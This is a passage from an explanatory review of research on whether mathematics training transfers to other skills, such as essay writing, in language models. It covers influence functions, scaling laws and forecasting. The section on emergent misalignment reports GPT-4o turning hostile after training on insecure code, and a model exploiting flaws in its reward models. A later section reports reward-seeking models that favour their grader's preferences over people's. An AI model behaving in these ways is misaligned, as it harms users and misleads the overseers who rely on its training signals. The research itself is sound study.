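For the smallest Qwen model, 72% of reworded problems stayed in the same group. At that rate, a problem would stay in its group through three independent changes 37% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72), so at most 63% of problems would change group at least once. This is almost exactly the observed figure, though the expected figure is probably a little lower because the problems had 2.6 requested methods on average. The evidence that changing the method has an effect is therefore convincing for Ministral but weak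 for some of the other models.

Goudarzi and colleagues also point out that they changed the models' instructions, not their internal activity. So they can't say which parts of a model carry out a given method. The program never grouped solutions from different collections together, so the study doesn't show that one method looks the same inside a model wherever it occurs.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested whether training transfers along these lines. The researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions that shared either the topic or the method of the test problems. One method was complement reasoning, in which you find what you don't want and subtract it from the whole. For example, you can count the numbers up to 100 that aren't multiples of 7 by subtracting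 the 14 that are, or find the area of a ring by subtracting the hole. Solutions that used the same method helped more than solutions on the same topic, even though the same-method solutions came from a different branch of mathematics.

If the same is true beyond mathematics, then whether mathematics improves writing is too broad a question. Problems that require working backwards might help a model plot a detective story, while others might not help with any kind of writing. But both Clemson studies cover only mathematics, and it isn't clear what would count as using the same method in a story.

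### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also look for shared machinery by asking which training documents affected an answer. Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effect with influence functions. These functions use the model's parameters to calculate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more during training.

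In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The documents that most influenced an answer often shared words with it in small models, but were more likely to share its theme in larger ones. In the larger models, documents in one language also had more influence on answers in another, which fits the later finding that larger models share more features between languages.

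In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues compared the training documents that influenced models' answers to factual questions with those that influenced their answers to simple mathematics problems. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on different documents. For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type. They rarely contained the answer but often showed how to find it, for instance through a worked formula or code. The models seemed to have learned procedures that they could reuse with different numbers.

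Code therefore influences mathematical answers, which is evidence that the two technical subjects share some machinery. A similar study of prose could test whether worked solutions to mathematics problems are among the documents that most influence a good essay. The results would be harder to interpret, because a document can influence an essay through its facts, vocabulary or structure, and the calculation gives a single number for all of them. Influence functions are also approximate, and they estimate the effect of small changes in how much a document counts, not the effect of a whole course of mathematics training.

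### Emergent misalignment and the model's character

The spillover that researchers understand best affects behaviour rather than skill. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were like this. The effect is called emergent misalignment.

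Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect apparently came from the original examples implying that the assistant was willing to harm the people it was helping.

OpenAI researchers later found features that help explain the change. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. This evidence connects narrow training to a change inside the model and a change in behaviour elsewhere, which research on mathematics and prose has not done.

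A character trait can spread easily because it is relevant to every reply. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to get high scores from flawed reward models. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Suppressing these features made the model recommend vegetables instead.

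Most skills are different because a model needs them only for certain tasks. A feature for factoring polynomials, for example, has little opportunity to affect a letter of condolence. GPT-4o could already write hostile text before its training on insecure code, and the training changed how often it did so. If mathematics training works in the same way, it might shift a model towards the character of a careful expert, who also writes carefully. But a correct answer is much weaker evidence of how its author writes than deliberately unsafe code is of its author's intentions.

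In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, with the same neuron in the original model. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which provides some support for the idea that training redirects what is already there. Lindsey and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in Claude. Later training seemed to combine existing features for various kinds of harm into a new, general feature for harmful requests, so Claude may have gained a concept it didn't have before.

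Even changes in character don't always spread across contexts. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but Lindsey's experience suggests that developers can't count on them. If broad effects are unreliable even for character, which is relevant to every reply, there is little reason to assume them for a skill such as planning.

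### Whether features are real

All this work assumes that features exist in the model and aren't just a convenient way for researchers to describe it. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that interpretability research often makes the mistake of reification, or treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. They compare it with early IQ research, in which psychologists such as Spearman treated the general factor in people's test scores as a real quantity called intelligence.

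Weatherby and colleagues object that statistical analysis will produce such a factor from almost any data. Even a dataset combining oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews would return a principal component. The same objection applies to the general factor in benchmark scores. They add that AI laboratories disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them, so a feature may reflect the method used to find it as much as the model.

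Intervention experiments address part of this objection well. Nobody can swap one person's general factor for another's, but researchers can replace the "Texas" features in Claude with "California" ones and change its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". That would be very surprising if the features were only a statistical artefact. The answer that changes is the original model's, not the replacement network's.

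But an intervention doesn't show that researchers have divided the model into the right parts. Altering any of several overlapping patterns might change the answer, and a label such as "planning" is a person's interpretation of the passages where a feature is active. If researchers found a "planning" feature active in both a proof and an essay, they would still have to show that it did the same job in each.

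Researchers disagree about the right unit of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe, so there is no need to extract features with a second network. From a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when their activity is positive and one when it is negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also defend neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

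One of their examples shows why shared machinery doesn't guarantee transfer. A single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but learning more about the Bible wouldn't make the model better at computer security. Proofs and essays could likewise share a feature that matters little to the quality of either.

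### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tracks a feature through mathematics training and shows that it causes better prose. Huan and colleagues measured how much mathematics training changed a model's output, and Bai and colleagues measured how much it changed the parameters, but the size of a change doesn't show what the model learned.

An experiment that could show it would have several steps:

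1. Train one copy of a model on mathematics alone and another copy, for the same amount of time, on an unrelated subject. The starting model should already answer requests well.
2. Have skilled readers compare essays by the original and both copies, without knowing which is which.
3. If the mathematics copy writes better, find the features or neurons that changed in that copy but not in the other, and that are active in both its solutions and its essays.
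4. Return those features to their original level while the model writes, and check whether the improvement disappears. Changing an equal number of other features shouldn't have the same effect.
5. Increase the same features in the original model, and check whether its essays improve without any mathematics training.

Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning would be a reasonable start on the third step. The second step may be the greater obstacle, because researchers need a clear improvement in prose to trace, and experiments on mathematics training haven't yet produced one in a model that already wrote well.

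Essays would also be much harder to study than the prompts researchers have explained so far. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes one word, and anyone can see whether the answer is right. An essay's quality depends on thousands of tokens, and a feature that helps organise the opening might make the ending repetitive. Lindsey and colleagues say that better methods for detecting shared mechanisms could help answer broad questions, such as those about the transfer of skills from one area, like code, to another.

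## Can transfer be predicted before training?

If developers could predict transfer, they would know whether mathematics training would help or harm a model's prose before paying for it. Predictions would also be a good test of the competing explanations, because predicting which abilities will improve is much harder than explaining the results afterwards. Researchers can predict some things about training very accurately, but not yet how training on one skill will affect another.

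### What scaling laws predict well

The most reliable forecasts are of loss, a model's average error in predicting text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30.

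In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as the computation used in training grows. Each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. Scaling laws like this one extrapolate well. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of how well a model predicts any one kind. Suppose that 1% of the tokens are mathematical. If the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.01. It would fall by the same amount if the loss on mathematics stayed the same and the loss on everything else fell by about 0.01.

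Even the loss on a particular test doesn't determine the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%. After more training, it gives them 20% and 25%. The loss on the right answer has improved, but the model now chooses the wrong one. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified this as a main reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, since one must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

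### How much pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a formula for transfer itself. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on English text first and then on Python. For each model that had started with English, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the English. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and it follows a simple law:

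D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for English to Python |
|---|---|---|
| D_T | Effective data transferred, in characters of Python | Calculated |
| D_F | Python used in fine-tuning, in characters | Chosen by the researcher |
| N | Number of parameters, leaving out those that represent vocabulary and position | Chosen by the researcher |
| k | A constant that sets the overall scale | 19,000 |
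| α | How fast the transferred amount grows with the fine-tuning data | 0.18 |
| β | How fast it grows with the size of the model | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774. That is roughly 142 million characters, so by this estimate the English was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model was given. The measured figure was about 1,000 times, so although the law fits well over a wide range of sizes, it can be wrong by a factor of two in a single case.

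Making a model ten times as large would multiply what it gains from pretraining by 2.4, while ten times as much Python data would multiply that gain by only 1.5.

Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close two kinds of text are, with a smaller number meaning closer. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000, while β stayed the same. In the example above, the transferred amount would rise to about 546 million characters. The researchers had expected the other languages to help more. The value of α for transfer from English to Python needn't match the value for Python to English. Mathematics and prose could likewise help each other by different amounts.

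The English pretraining text may have contained some Python, which could explain the benefit without transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if it made up 0.3% of their pretraining text. If hidden Python were the whole explanation, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount increased by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original benefit was probably real transfer.

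The law holds only when Python data is scarce, which the researchers define as at most a tenth of the amount a model needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python data was plentiful, small models trained first on English did worse than models trained on Python alone. The researchers call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to make the parameters harder to change.

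The law can forecast transfer only after some training, because nobody can work out k and α from a description of English and Python. A researcher has to fine-tune several models on the target data to fit the constants, and can then use the law to predict results for larger models or datasets. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends the approach to several language datasets and measures loss directly instead of converting it into an equivalent amount of data, but it also fits its formula to finished training runs.

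Hernandez and colleagues tested only how well models predict Python code, and they say it is unclear whether their findings would hold for reinforcement learning. There is good reason to doubt that they would, because in reinforcement learning the training data changes as the model does, and training raises a reward instead of lowering a prediction error. There is therefore no obvious equivalent of D_F to count.

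The law can't be applied to the quality of a model's own essays because there is no agreed way to measure their error. A researcher could easily calculate the model's loss on good essays, but loss, like perplexity, measures only how well the model predicts existing text.

### Sudden jumps in test scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Some arithmetic abilities seemed to fit this definition. Models of several sizes scored close to zero, then scores improved sharply in larger models. If this were common, forecasting transfer would be nearly impossible, because a skill could show no sign of improving before a sudden jump.

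Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from harsh scoring. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, and each digit is equally likely to be right, steady progress looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
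| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises smoothly, while the right one stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

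This account convincingly explains many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests, models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Harsh scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is no use to someone who needs the answer.

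Later attempts to forecast test scores have had mixed success:

- OpenAI predicted how many of a selected set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.
- Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models for about 1% of the cost of the two larger ones they wanted to predict. They forecast accuracy to within 2 points on four multiple-choice tests, but on four others the average error was 6.9 points.
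- Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing data on many tests and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as a different validation dataset, could change the trend completely.

All these forecasts concern models that get more of the same training. Predicting transfer from mathematics to essays would also require accounting for a change of subject, and none of the tests involved judging prose.

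### Hidden properties of the training data

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found that neither the similarity between tasks nor the quality of the training data reliably predicted transfer. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, each on 10,000 examples from a single dataset, using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They tested every copy on every task. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

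| Fine-tuned on | School mathematics | Large-number arithmetic | Code | Product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Large-number arithmetic | 13.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 8.5 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Product reviews | 14.6 | 6.0 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 77.2 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 7.0 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 91.5 |

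Training on product reviews improved school mathematics more than training on arithmetic did, even though the review tasks only involve judging whether a customer or viewer liked something. Training on code raised the school mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on school mathematics lowered the code score by about one point. A drop that small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that mathematics had no effect on code. Similar tasks didn't always help each other. Training on a second set of product reviews, from Amazon, cut the score on the first set from 63.6 to 40.0.

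Krishna and colleagues think that less visible properties of the data, such as the length of the answers, explain some of these results. Models tend to carry the length they learned over to new tasks. Solutions to the school problems are about as long as the code examples, while answers to the arithmetic problems are very short. But code and school problems also both need several steps, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of reasoning. The experiment in which Zhou and colleagues shortened the solutions to the same problems is better evidence that length matters.

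The balance of the labels can also affect transfer. About 20% of the product reviews were negative. When the researchers raised this to 50%, the trained model's score on film reviews fell from 77.2 to 57.8, not far above guessing, even though the subject of the training reviews hadn't changed. The paper reports a similar comparison for detecting toxic text, but it gives one of the scores as 39.1 in one place and 49.1 in another, and with the higher figure the effect almost disappears.

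The researchers found these properties by investigating surprising results, which is easier than identifying them in advance. Principal component analysis helped only a little. They labelled the main component "reasoning" because it included mathematics and code, but it also included product reviews.

If the same is true of prose, the mathematical content of the training may matter less than incidental features, such as the length of the solutions and whether they use numbered steps. Developers rarely report these details.

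### Forecasts from the early part of a training run

Forecasting transfer should be easier once some training results are available. Cheng and colleagues, who theorise that transfer depends on which strategies training favours, tried this while training Qwen on mathematics. They fitted curves to the model's scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation, and compared the new scores with the curves.

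One of the curves is very simple:

score = starting score + B × ln(C ÷ C_ref)

C is the computation used so far, C_ref is the amount at which the score begins to change from its starting value, and B is the rate of improvement. Each doubling of C adds 0.69 × B to the score. With the published values of B, that is about 3.9 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 3.2 on planning and 0.9 on code. The other curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, because scores must eventually stop rising.

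The mathematics forecasts held up well. The model had trained only on mathematics, so the forecasts for code and planning were the ones that involved transfer, and they were less reliable. The early code scores barely constrained the S-shaped curve and gave almost no information about where the improvement would stop. The best fit had a ceiling of 100% and a halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, far more than the run used.

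Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost the same, and which one turned out to be right depended on the training data. The run trained only on mathematics kept following the simple curve. A second run, which added about 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, levelled off, so the simple curve predicted scores that were too high.

The programming problems had other effects that would have been hard to predict. At step 200, the mixed run scored 46.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1 for mathematics alone, and 72.1 on planning, compared with 66.1. It scored lower on following instructions, at 56.7 compared with 59.6. A small amount of code apparently helped competition mathematics more than it helped some everyday skills, although with only one run of each kind, the differences could be due to chance.

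Cheng and colleagues also proved that both curves are good approximations over a limited stretch of training. The proof assumes that transfer is positive, so it can help predict how quickly another skill will improve but not whether it will.

Another approach forecasts the model's parameters instead of its scores. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* covers 13 models and ten training algorithms. A single pattern of change in each block of parameters accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This pattern grew in a nearly straight line, so copies of the model saved early in training were enough to estimate later ones. In principle, researchers could estimate the fully trained model this way and have readers judge its essays before the run finishes. But the 99% figure applies to reasoning, and the small remainder of the change could matter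 more for prose than it does for reasoning.

### Why some habits spread during training

A forecast made before any training would need a theory of which habits will spread. Several recent attempts borrow from the mathematics of evolution, where a trait's growth depends on how common it already is and how much it helps. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this kind for reinforcement learning. In words:

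change in an answer's probability = learning rate × current probability × support + random variation

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. An answer's support is a sum over all the training problems and the model's answers to them. A training answer contributes more to this sum if the model gives it often, if it scores well above average, and if making it more likely also tends to make the answer whose support is being calculated more likely.

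Suppose that a model starts 40% of its essays with a plan and 1% with a line of dialogue, and that the learning rate times the support is 0.1 for both. Ignoring random variation, one training step raises the plan to 44% and the dialogue to 1.1%. The plan gains 40 times as many percentage points despite having the same support, and other openings become less common. Random variation can easily wipe out the dialogue's small gain.

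Transfer depends on the last part of the support, the links between answers, which play much the same role as the overlaps in Cheng and colleagues' theory. Researchers could in principle estimate these links before training, but the links change as the model does, so a forecast based on their starting values would get less reliable with every training step.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and report that it held. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many settings. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from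 a toy model.

For mathematics and prose, this suggests the same conclusion as Amodei's argument about variety. But strategies that work in many settings needn't be good ones. These researchers are most interested in the example of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and produces that. Such a model might write essays that a model judge scores highly but other readers find boring.

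The evidence on reward-seeking also shows how hard it is to generalise from one model. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training favoured their grader's preferences more when these conflicted with other people's. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the same test on Olmo 3, which didn't show the effect. This was one person's course project on a much weaker model, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it.

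### Uneven gains within one field

Transfer is hard to predict even between tasks that seem to need the same expertise. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. But they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

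An engineer who could do the first job well would probably have at least some ability at the second, and both involve code, the skill in which models have improved most. These figures don't measure transfer directly, because OpenAI hasn't said how much it trained the agents on each kind of task, and its staff chose which tasks to give them. But they show that the most advanced models are still much better at some skills than at closely related ones. Writing essays has much less in common with mathematics than these two jobs have with each other.

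### Why forecasts fail

Outsiders can't tell transfer from direct training in commercial models because developers don't disclose the training data. This is probably the biggest obstacle to predicting transfer in these models, and it also limits Burnham's proposed test. The problem is growing. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that large models now train in around a million different environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computation than pretraining. Reflection AI's model Beam spent under four weeks pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500. Lambert also doubts whether true base models still exist, since developers now add reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins. Experiments that start from a clean base model may therefore have little relevance to current practice.

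Transfer also depends on the starting model. Identical mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on more than half of the tests outside mathematics, so a forecast based only on the training data would be wrong for at least one of them on those tests.

Measures of prose quality are so noisy that a real effect could go unnoticed. If readers preferred the mathematics-trained model's essays 60% of the time, an experiment with about 200 comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting this. But suppose a model judge replaced the readers, agreeing with them 58% of the time, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and making mistakes that favoured neither version. The 60% preference would shrink to 51.6%, because the judge's errors would cancel out most of its correct verdicts. Detecting that would take roughly 7,700 comparisons, while the Creative Writing v3 benchmark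 has 96 pieces per model.

Researchers also rarely repeat a training run, because each one is expensive. In the closest thing to a repetition, two teams, Cheng and colleagues and Huan and colleagues, each used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base on nearly the same collection of mathematics problems.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, before and after | Cheng and colleagues, before and after |
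|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Both teams found that mathematics, planning and common sense improved, but by different amounts. On the remaining two tests, one team found positive transfer and the other negative. Part of the difference must come from how they ran the tests, since the same untrained model scored 10.7 on planning in one study and 54.3 in the other. The rest may come from the length of training, its settings or chance, but one run per team isn't enough to tell which.
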